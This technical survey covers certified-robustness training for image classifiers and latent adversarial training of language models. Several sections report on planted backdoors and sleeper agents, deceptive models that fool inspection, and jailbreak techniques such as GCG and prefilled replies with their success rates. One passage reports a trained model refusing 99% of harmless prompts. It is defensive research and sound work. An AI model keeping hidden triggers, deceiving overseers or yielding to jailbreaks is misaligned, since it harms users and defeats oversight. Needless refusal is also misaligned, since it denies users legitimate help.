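Mirman and colleagues report that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers had an accuracy above 95% by 2021. A developer who wants certificates for changes of 2/255 therefore loses more than a tenth of the correct answers on unaltered images, and still gets no certificate for a third of the images. A network trained for certificates at 8/255, a change people can barely see, misclassifies over 40% of unaltered images.

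Some of the shortfall at 2/255 is due to the verifier. The normal-width network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of images, depending on how many of the images that timed out could be proved robust. For the wide network the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. At 8/255 there are few timeouts, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy only slightly.

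*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) compares certified training with adversarial training on several image tasks and finds that certified training mostly leads to more errors, both on unaltered images and under attack. A developer who only wants to withstand known attacks therefore has little reason to use it. An exception is adversarial training with a single gradient step, which sometimes produces a network that resists that attack but fails against stronger ones. Durand found that adding an IBP term prevented this in some settings.

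### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Since IBP's main fault is looseness, training with a tighter relaxation should give better networks. Jovanović and colleagues tested this with five relaxations, using each for both training and certification. To measure a relaxation's tightness, they used it to certify one normally trained MNIST network at many perturbation sizes and took the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

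| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified on MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | Certified on CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with IBP intermediate limits | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Ran out of memory |

DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound. hBox treats linear layers and stable ReLUs exactly but uses plain intervals for unstable ReLUs. IBP, the loosest relaxation, produced the most certifiable network in both columns. It also did so for nearly every other combination of dataset and network. The exception was one clothing-image classifier, where CROWN with IBP bounds certified 41.1% and IBP certified 40.4%.

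Good weights for the tighter relaxations must exist. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it can certify everything that IBP can on the IBP-trained network. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Gradient descent must be failing to find those weights, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons.

Some relaxations make the training loss jump when a parameter changes only slightly. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and an output of max(0, x + b) + 1, where b is a trainable constant. For b near 0, the lowest possible output is 1. When b is just below 0, CROWN uses a flat lower line for the ReLU and gets the correct lower bound of 1. When b is just above 0, it switches to the line x + b, and the bound drops to about 0 even though the network has hardly changed. The gradient just before the jump does not indicate that it is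 coming. A large network can have such a jump at every unstable ReLU. IBP and DeepZ do not produce these jumps.

The loss can also become a very complicated function of the weights. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on earlier weights, and each further layer nests these fractions inside others. If only the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the bound is a ratio of two polynomials. For a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, Jovanović and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 18 million on the degree of these polynomials. Under IBP, the bound is instead piecewise linear. The more complicated functions produced by DeepZ and CROWN have many poor local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

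These explanations fit the results, since every relaxation that did worse than IBP has at least one of the two faults. But the relaxations differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much each fault matters. Jovanović and colleagues therefore also made IBP artificially looser, with and without jumps. At one setting, the smooth version certified 45.4% of MNIST images. A slightly tighter version with a few jumps certified 73.8%, while one with many jumps certified 20.1%. So tightness does help training, and its benefit can outweigh the harm from a few jumps.

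Repairing the tighter relaxations was difficult. For example, removing the switch between CROWN's lower lines created jumps elsewhere, and removing those jumps made the relaxation much looser. None of the repaired versions beat IBP. Methods that combine losses can do better than IBP alone, and a mixture of IBP with CROWN often does.

### What a verifiable network can compute

Even a perfect optimiser cannot find a good, verifiable network if none exists. Whether one exists depends on whether the bounds must be exact or can be slightly loose.

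If a small error is acceptable, IBP doesn't in principle restrict which continuous functions a verifiable network can approximate. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and, for every box in the region, has IBP bounds within the tolerance of the function's true range on that box. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it.

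IBP cannot always give exact bounds. Mirman and colleagues consider three points on a line, each two units from the next, with alternating labels. A perfectly robust classifier would keep each point's label constant up to the midpoint between neighbours. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but they proved that for every ReLU network of any depth, IBP fails to prove the correct label on some interval that stops short of the midpoints.

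They also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. If the label has to stay constant only within a distance r of each point, where r is at most 1, IBP cannot certify any such network on ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more alternating points. At r = 0.5, the threshold is nine points.

Mirman and colleagues think these results explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, which seems too strong. The three-point result depends on requiring proofs for intervals arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels. If every interval keeps some fixed distance from the boundary, the approximation theorem guarantees that some deep enough network can be verified on all of them. Images of different classes are usually much further apart than 2/255, so the theorems do not show that 66% is near any limit.

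Baader and colleagues extended the analysis to tighter relaxations. They call a relaxation precise for a network if its limits equal the true range of outputs on every box, and asked which piecewise linear functions have such a network:

| Relaxation | One input | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | All functions that never fall or never rise, but not \|x\| | Not even max(x, y) |
| DeepPoly and the triangle | Also all convex functions, such as \|x\| | Not even max(x, y) |
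| Multi-neuron | All functions | See below |

The failure on max(x, y) is surprising because the function never decreases when either input increases, so its values at two corners of a box give its range on that box. The obvious network computes y + max(0, x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x − y)/2 + ½, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network for max(x, y) avoids loose bounds on every box.

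*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a relaxation that also includes y gives the correct bound. Since x is at most 1, the ReLU is at most 1 − y, and adding y gives at most 1.

But they also proved that multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier. In their example, two activations can reach a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), as well as two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set containing both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). Later layers compute |a₁ − 1| + |a₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for all reachable activations but 0 at (1, 1). Even the best relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot rule that point out, and larger weights can make the resulting error arbitrarily large. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact. Relaxing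 several layers together is not enough, because extra layers that just copy their inputs can separate the two parts of the network.

This barrier limits what a verifier can do with a given network, but not which functions a verifiable network can compute. Mao and colleagues proved that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by a network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly on a given region. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so building the network requires already knowing the range that the verifier is meant to find. They suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, but leave a practical method to future work.

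All these limits assume exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) shows that they do not carry over to the floating-point arithmetic computers use. Its networks use rounding to collapse a whole interval to a single value, and IBP can bound them exactly. This construction also proves only existence and does not give a way to train an image classifier.

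### Searching for bad activations inside the relaxation

Convex layer-wise adversarial training (COLT), which Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced, combines a verifier's relaxation with an attacker's search. It trains the network in stages:

1. Train the whole network on bad inputs that PGD finds in the box around each training image, as in ordinary adversarial training.
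2. Freeze the first layer, and compute a convex region that contains everything this layer can output for inputs in the box.
3. Run PGD inside that region to find activations that give the remaining layers a high loss.
4. Update the remaining layers to lower the loss at those activations.
5. Freeze the next layer, compute a new region there, and repeat.

For the region, COLT can use the DeepZ relaxation, which places each unstable ReLU's output between two parallel lines. In the earlier network with two ReLUs, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1. Every point in the region then has the form

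a₁ = z₁/2 + ½ + e₁/2 and a₂ = z₂/2 + ½ + e₂/2,

where x₁, x₂, e₁ and e₂ can each take any value between −1 and 1. PGD can adjust these four numbers and clip each one to its range after every step, which is far easier than projecting a₁ and a₂ back onto a complicated shape.

The harm score is a₁ + a₂ = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2. PGD raises x₁, e₁ and e₂ to 1 and reaches a score of 3, the same false alarm that the triangle relaxation produced. With the first layer frozen, training could multiply both output weights by 0.8. This would lower the highest score in the region to 2.4, below the threshold of 2.5, so the relaxation could then prove the property. A real classifier must achieve this while keeping the differences it needs to tell the classes apart.

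The search in step 3 acts as a relaxed adversary, like later attacks on the activations of language models, but COLT's region contains every activation that the box of inputs can produce. A failed search still doesn't prove that the network is robust, because PGD may not find the highest loss in the region.

COLT therefore certifies the finished network separately. The published code (SRI Lab, ETH Zurich, 2020) uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, and can take several days to certify 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% standard accuracy. The best competing results at the time were 54.0% and 71.5%.

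This large improvement came from a relaxation that does poorly when training minimises its bound directly. One plausible reason is that PGD evaluates the remaining layers at actual points, so the loss does not pass through a long chain of relaxed layers.

A weakness of the staged training is that lowering the loss inside the region does not shrink the region, which depends only on layers that are already frozen. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) instead optimises an attack loss and a provable bound jointly, which is closer to what MTL-IBP later did.

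COLT was still the state of the art when Mirman and colleagues wrote in 2021. By 2023, according to Baader and colleagues, all the leading methods used IBP. The normal-width MTL-IBP network of 2026 beats COLT by about five percentage points on both measures at 2/255, without training layer by layer. TAPS, a 2023 method from Vechev's group, still searches over activations. It uses IBP to compute a box partway through the network and then runs PGD inside that box.

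## Training against a relaxed adversary

Some failures depend on an input that the trainer cannot construct. For instance, a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 could pass every test its developers write and then fail once someone publishes the factors.

A relaxed adversary can expose such failures during training by describing a situation in which the model would fail, or by changing the model's activations as if that situation had arisen.

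### Describing the input

Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs, the descriptions that stand in for actual inputs. It must be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if it fails on any, the adversary must be able to find one easily. These requirements can conflict, because a richer set of descriptions helps the adversary but may make it impossible for the model to pass. For example, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a fair description, but "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone" is unfair because it defines the input by the failure, so no model could behave acceptably on it.

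In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger turns this into a training penalty. The adversary is a question put to an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult many copies of it: on what kind of input is the model particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable? In the simplest version, the same overseer then judges whether the model really is unacceptable on such inputs, and the model pays a fixed penalty if so. Hubinger prefers a penalty that also depends on how likely the situation is:

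penalty = P(x fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α)

Here α is the description and x is an input the model receives in deployment. Suppose one such input in a million contains the factors, and the model misbehaves on 90% of those. The penalty is then 9 × 10⁻⁷. A vaguer description can give the same penalty. If one input in a hundred is a question about cryptography, and all the failures are among these questions, the model misbehaves on 0.009% of them. The adversary therefore doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, but an overseer is much more likely to notice a failure rate of 90% than one of 0.009%.

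The first factor also keeps the model from being penalized for unfair descriptions. If no input in deployment would make the model want to kill everyone, that factor is 0, so the penalty is too.

But this penalty no longer measures the worst case. If both estimates are right, it is a lower bound on the share of deployment inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and it is less than that share when the description omits some failures. A catastrophic trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs adds almost nothing to the loss.

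The overseer must also estimate the second probability without seeing the factors. Hubinger suggests it could, because a trigger matters only if the model can recognise it, and an overseer that includes copies of the model should have all of the model's information about triggers. This works only if the overseer has inspection tools that a deceptive model cannot fool. The overseer must also be trustworthy, so Hubinger suggests using an older version of the model that people still trust. For some triggers, the adversary cannot show that any matching input exists. Hubinger's 2019 example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew then whether one existed.

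Neither Christiano's requirements nor Hubinger's penalty needs gradients. The descriptions are sentences that a person or a language model could write. In the experiments below, the adversary instead changes activations, for which gradients are available.

### Changing the activations

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes a concrete form of relaxed adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's activations. If one activation turns on when the input contains the factors, the adversary can turn it on without knowing them, and training can then penalise what the model does next. Jermyn compares this to an intrusive thought. The adversary forces something harmful into the model's processing of a harmless input, and the model learns not to act on it.

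An adversary without limits can always make the model fail, for instance by raising the score of a forbidden word in the last layer. Jermyn therefore proposed keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. To meet Christiano's two requirements, the limits must be loose enough for the adversary to find real failures but tight enough that a model can still behave well.

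A reader of the proposal showed how a tight cap on the change to each activation can fail. If the switch is near 0 when off and very large when on, the adversary cannot flip it directly. It would have to find small changes to many earlier activations that together turn the switch on, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could concentrate it on one activation or spread it over many. A limit on the Euclidean length of the change allows this, and the language-model experiments below use one.

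Another reader asked whether training would just push the model towards internals that are harder to attack. Jermyn agreed there was some pressure in that direction, but hoped genuine robustness would be easier to learn. Jermyn also expected the method to fail on a model that was already robustly deceptive, so the method would have to be applied from early in training. The experiments so far have mostly fine-tuned finished models.

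### The algorithm

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the trainer splits the network at the point of attack. Call the earlier layers f and the later ones g, so that the unattacked output for an input x is g(f(x)). The procedure is:

1. Choose which layers to attack, a norm that measures the size of a change, and a radius ε.
2. Run the network on a training input to get the activations f(x).
3. Use PGD to find a change δ, of size at most ε, that makes the output bad.
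4. Hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the network behaves well despite it.
5. Update the weights on ordinary data too, so that the network keeps its abilities.
6. Repeat with new inputs.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted adversary, which tries to make the right output y as unlikely as possible. If L is the training loss, the objective is

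min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's weights. This needs no information about the failure, only examples of good behaviour.

A targeted adversary instead aims for a particular bad output ỹ, such as a harmful answer to a harmful request. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, have it choose the δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), and then train the model to give the good output y under that δ. The adversary and the trainer are then working with different losses. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, combine the two into a single min-max objective:

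min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ < 6 of [L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)]

The adversary raises the quantity in brackets by making the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely. Training lowers it. Assogba and colleagues used these settings:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Activations attacked | The token embeddings and the residual stream at layers 8, 16 and 24 |
| Norm and radius | Euclidean, 6 |
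| Search | 16 steps of PGD with a learning rate of 0.001 |
| Weight updates | 4 for each search |
| Length of training | 500 steps |
| Weights trained | Small added matrices (LoRA adapters) of rank 64 |

The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Sheshadri and colleagues also attack this stream at several layers, with a separate limit for each. They change only the activations at the prompt's tokens, because the adversary and the trainer use different completions.

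For step 5, they either alternate LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations or penalise the model when its predictions on such conversations drift from the original model's. The penalty generally worked better.

Casper and colleagues point out that an adversary that edits activations can create patterns that no real input produces. They see this as an advantage, because the adversary may find failures that a search over inputs would miss. They attack activations to train a model that copes with unfamiliar inputs, not to defend against someone who can edit activations. COLT, the layer-by-layer method for image classifiers, searched a region that contained every activation its box of inputs could produce. LAT's ball comes with no such guarantee, so someone would have to check how it relates to the activations that inputs can produce.

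### A small network under attack

The network with two ReLUs shows how strongly the radius affects the adversary's highest score. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, its ReLUs receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its harm score is the sum of their outputs. At the training input (0, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both 0. If the adversary may move the pair (z₁, z₂) by a Euclidean distance of up to r, the highest score it can reach is r√2, at z₁ = z₂ = r/√2.

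| Radius | Highest score in the ball | Comparison with real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | Misses the true maximum of 2 |
| 1.41 | 2 | Matches the true maximum |
| 2 | 2.83 | Higher than any real input can produce |

The reachable pairs fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, whose corners are at a distance of 2 from the centre, so the smallest ball around the training input that covers them all has radius 2. This ball also contains the unreachable point where z₁ and z₂ are both 1.41, which would need x₁ = 1.41. With a threshold of 2.5, that point is a false alarm. A radius of 1.41 happens to give the right answer, but a trainer would already have to know the true maximum to choose it.

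Training could remove the false alarm by shrinking the output weights, as in the COLT example. This would also lower the score of every real input with a positive one, although none of those inputs violated the property. A language model can lose useful behaviour in the same way when it learns to resist activations that no text would cause.

PGD may also fail to find the highest score in the ball. If it starts at (−0.3, −0.4), both ReLUs are off and the gradient is 0, so PGD never moves and returns a score of 0. It also gets stuck if it starts from the unchanged activations at (0, 0), because software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0. If only one ReLU is on at the start, PGD keeps increasing that ReLU's input and never turns on the other.

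| Random start | Chance | Final score, radius 1 | Final score, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ReLUs off | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| One on, one off | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both on | 1/4 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

With a radius of 2, three quarters of the random starts therefore stay below the threshold of 2.5, even though the ball contains points above it. Ten restarts would reduce the chance of missing those points to about 6%. Smooth activation functions rarely have a gradient of exactly 0, but a search can still stall where the gradient is close to 0.

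### Failures with an unknown trigger

LAT is promising mainly because it might deal with failures whose triggers the trainer doesn't have. Researchers can test this by planting a backdoor (also called a trojan), a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then train the model with LAT, without using the trigger, and check whether the behaviour survives.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on three kinds of model. For each, they compared it with random changes to activations and with adversarial training that attacked the input. For text, they attacked the embeddings, because words are discrete and an attack can't use gradients to change them directly.

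The image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight trojans. A patch pasted into the image triggered four of them, and a feature that occurs naturally in some images triggered the other four. After fine-tuning the classifier on clean images, the team tested it on the eight triggers and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They measured the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness by the area under a curve. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for the patch trojans, but by only 1.5% more for the natural ones. Adversarial training on pixels usually left the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

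LAT's advantage was much smaller on text. The second model classified passages by whether they described someone being injured. The team planted eight trojans, each by repeating a mislabelled example 250 times. LAT improved on adversarial training by 1.1% on human-written attacks and 1.0% on the trojans.

The third model was Llama-2-7b-chat. The team first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, along with eight trojans, each a keyword that triggered a nonsensical reply. They then fine-tuned it on desirable examples alone. They did this with two datasets. LAT removed the trojans better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other, although the trojans were the same. With some settings, all three kinds of training made a trojan more entrenched.

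Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They chose each layer by trying several and looking for both high accuracy and high robustness. That choice would be harder for a developer who doesn't know what failure to test for.

Sheshadri and colleagues got clearer results with targeted attacks on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret keyword. The trainers did not use the keywords, but they did know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, and gave the adversary a dataset of harmful replies to aim for. They compared preference training, which teaches a model to favour harmless replies over harmful ones, with the same training under LAT. A separate model scored the safety of the replies, with higher scores for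 safer ones. For four of the models, the average scores were:

| Model | Trigger present, before training | After preference training | After preference training with LAT | The LAT model without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Preference training barely helped model C, and it strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. Adding LAT helped every time, and reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that attacking activations can make up for a missing trigger. But the trigger still lowered the LAT models' scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose hidden bad behaviour survives safety training. That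 claim seems too strong, since the evidence comes from five models with keyword triggers and a known type of harm.

### Jailbreaks and unwanted knowledge

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary harmful requests and had it push the model towards answering them. The table shows how often different kinds of attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The last column shows results for LAT combined with a similar attack on the embeddings.

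| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided search for extra text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

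Training included direct harmful requests, but none of the other four kinds of attack. The table has no column for refusal training with the embedding attack alone, so part of the improvement may come from that attack. The true attack success rates may also be lower, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. However, in manual tests the team could still get forbidden instructions by first asking an innocent question about history.

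The main advantage over attacking text was speed. On Llama-2-7B, the combination needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, a method that trains on text found by GCG, and did at least as well on nearly every measure. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried untargeted LAT, which did about as well as the targeted kind against some attacks and much worse against others.

They also used LAT for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model so that no prompt can bring it out. They tested models on multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 62.5%. Training it to assign lower probability to hazardous documents reduced its score to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%. They then retrained each model on just two hazardous documents, repeated up to 20 times, and the scores rose to 63.0% without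 LAT and 55.4% with it.

Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights, even though the LAT model had scored almost as if it knew nothing. Across all the unlearning methods and both subjects tested, this brief retraining recovered 59.9% of the lost performance with LAT and 74.7% without. Someone who can only send prompts can't retrain the model, but the result is evidence against treating a low failure rate after LAT as a sign that the model can no longer fail.

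### How LAT fares in 2026

LAT's developers ran most of the 2024 experiments. In 2026, other groups used LAT as a baseline for their own methods and found larger drawbacks.

Assogba and colleagues applied it to four models with the settings given earlier, then tested them on 12 kinds of jailbreak. Their safety score is 100 when no attack gets any useful harmful content from the model. They also measured each model's knowledge, how well it followed precise instructions, and how fluent its replies to harmful requests were.

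| Model | Safety | Following instructions | Fluency | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

The two models that became almost perfectly safe lost most of their ability to follow instructions. The Llama model's replies were often hard to read, and a model that can't write clearly can't give clear harmful instructions. Qwen kept nearly all its abilities but remained much easier to jailbreak than those two.

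The settings may explain some of this. Assogba and colleagues report a single radius of 6 for all four models, and a change of that size may be large for one model's activations and small for another's. Sheshadri and colleagues had searched for a suitable radius in each experiment. Still, anyone using LAT on a new model has to do that search, and the results show how badly a poor choice can turn out.

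LAT can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which knowledge tests can miss. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained Qwen3-8B with targeted LAT and fine-tuned it on ordinary data to preserve its abilities. The original model refused 53% of harmless prompts that sound toxic, and the LAT model refused 99%. These needless refusals make the model less useful but not less safe, since they don't count as failures by the standard of acceptability. They also suggest a less impressive reason for the low success rate of jailbreaks, namely that the model refuses almost anything that sounds dangerous. Even so, in one example an adversarial prompt got it to explain how to make an illegal drug.

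Merzouk and colleagues also tried LAT without harmful requests, using 66 short statements from personality tests, such as "I insult people". The adversary pushed the model to agree with the statements, and training taught it to disagree. Jailbreaks then almost never succeeded, and the model refused only 66% of the harmless prompts. They had to stop after 30 training steps because the model's other abilities began to decline. On Llama-3-8B, LAT with harmful requests defended slightly better against some attacks. Merzouk and colleagues suspect that agreeableness and avoiding harm share some internal structure. If they are right, the adversary's target doesn't have to closely resemble the failure, but nobody can yet predict which failures a given target will cover.

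Classifiers provide a cleaner test because it is clear whether an attack succeeded. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to classify text, then attacked them by appending ten tokens to the input. Its LAT baseline was untargeted, ran eight PGD steps from a random start, and changed only the activations at the last 20 tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers that GCG changed.

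| Task and model | No defence | LAT | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 58% |
| Film reviews, Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 19% |
| Spam, Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 29% | 11% |
| Matching passwords, Pythia-1.4B | 92% | 88% | 4% |

LAT worked very well on film reviews but barely helped on the password task, even though the model classified every unattacked input correctly. Inputs in that task are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so adding ten tokens changes them greatly. He and colleagues suggest that LAT transfers poorly to attacks that are this large relative to the input. R2D2, which trained on actual adversarial text, did far better but needs much more computation. Even the 2% is only what a short attack found, using ten rounds of search on 100 examples.

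The quality of the search inside the training loop also matters. With eight steps of PGD, the search takes about two thirds of LAT's computation, so He and colleagues tried running it on a smaller copy of the network with some neurons removed. They then trained a small module in the full network to resist the changes that the search found. On the film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when PGD had used the full network, 33% when a quarter of the neurons in certain layers were missing, and 89% when half were. The adversary could change the activations by the same amount each time, but the changes it found on the smaller copies worked less well on the full network.

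## When a relaxed search amounts to a proof

A verifier succeeds by proving that nothing in its enlarged set violates the property. Success in latent adversarial training (LAT) means only that the adversary's search no longer finds a way to make the model misbehave, which doesn't prove that none exists. Three conditions account for the difference.

### Three conditions

Split a network at some layer, and let f be the layers before the split. An input x produces the activations f(x) and has the harm score h(x). A relaxed search replaces the activations that inputs really produce with another set S, gives each point s in S a score H(s), and returns a number U as the highest score. "No violation found" means that U is no higher than the threshold. This proves the property if, for every x in the input region,

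h(x) ≤ H(f(x)) ≤ U.

The two inequalities hold under these conditions:

- Coverage: S contains f(x) for every input x in the region.
- A guaranteed bound: no point in S has a score above U.
- A valid score: H has a value everywhere in S, including at unreachable activations, and H(f(x)) is never lower than h(x).

The score doesn't have to be accurate at unreachable activations. A score that is too high there may cause a false alarm, but one that is too low doesn't invalidate the proof, because no input produces those activations.

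Dropping any one condition can produce a false "proof". The network with two ReLUs has a true maximum of 2, so the property is false with a threshold of 1.5. The exact maximum over a ball of radius 1 around the training activations is 1.41, but the ball leaves out the inputs that score 2. A ball of radius 2 covers everything, but PGD returns 0 if it starts with both ReLUs off. If the score is (z₁ + z₂)/2 instead of a₁ + a₂, even a perfect search of the reachable set returns 1, because that expression equals x₁.

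Even a perfect search for the input with the highest cross-entropy loss can miss a misclassified one. Suppose a classifier has three classes. It classifies one input correctly, with both wrong logits 0.1 below the right one. It misclassifies another, with one wrong logit 0.1 above the right one and the other 3 below it. The loss is 1.03 on the first input and 0.77 on the second, so the search would return the correctly classified input. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, avoid this by attacking each wrong class separately.

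### Where LAT falls short

Convex relaxations meet all three conditions, provided the software has no bugs and accounts for rounding errors. Each layer's relaxed set contains everything the layer can output, a dual solution gives an upper bound on the score, and the relaxed problem assigns real outputs the same scores as the original problem.

LAT meets none of them in general. It searches a ball around the activations of some training inputs, and nothing ensures that other inputs' activations lie inside it. Casper and colleagues also clip the altered activations to the range found in the current batch, to keep the attack in a relevant part of the space. This excludes failures in which a rare trigger drives an activation far outside its usual range. Casper and colleagues also tried a distance measure that accounts for how much each neuron's activation varies, but it made no clear difference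 to the results.

PGD can stop short of the highest score in the ball, so LAT has no guaranteed bound either. LAT's score is also a poor proxy for harm. Targeted LAT measures the probability of a particular harmful reply, and a model that almost never gives that reply may still give a different harmful one. Untargeted LAT measures the probability of a particular good reply. That probability is informative for a classifier, because if the right answer has probability 0.99, the wrong answers have a combined probability of 0.01. But even a well-behaved chatbot gives any particular long reply a tiny probability, because there are many other good replies.

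Several training methods for image classifiers meet some of the conditions:

| | PGD searches the set | A sound method bounds the set |
|---|---|---|
| The set may leave out reachable points | LAT | SABR |
| The set contains every reachable point | COLT, TAPS | IBP, CROWN |

TAPS, Mao and colleagues' method of running PGD inside an IBP box, shows how much less accurate a guaranteed bound can be than an estimate without a guarantee. When the team compared several methods' estimates of the worst-case loss with its actual value on a small convolutional network, SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, explains that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel in TAPS. This means TAPS can err in either direction, so its estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound on the loss, whereas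 IBP's is because IBP never underestimates.

### Proof systems as extra attacks

In 2018, Paul Christiano explained why enlarging the adversary's set helps to prove worst-case guarantees, even though it gives the adversary more ways to win. He described himself as an outsider to verification and did not present the idea as new.

The adversary succeeds by finding one input on which the system behaves badly. The dual of that search is a list of every possible input, with a check that the system behaves well on each. The list is exponentially long and, relatedly, the adversary's search is exponentially hard. Christiano suggests viewing a proof system as giving the adversary extra attacks. With the right extra attacks, the search becomes much easier, and a much smaller certificate can show that the adversary must fail.

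Suppose a system has three inputs s₁, s₂ and s₃, each either −1 or 1, and a harm score of −(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃). At least two of the inputs must be equal, so the true maximum is 1. The exhaustive list has eight rows. A shorter argument uses the fact that a square is never negative:

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)² = 3 + 2(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃) ≥ 0,

so the score is at most 1.5. With 21 such inputs, the same one-line argument bounds the corresponding score by 10.5, where the true maximum is 10, and replaces a list of about two million rows.

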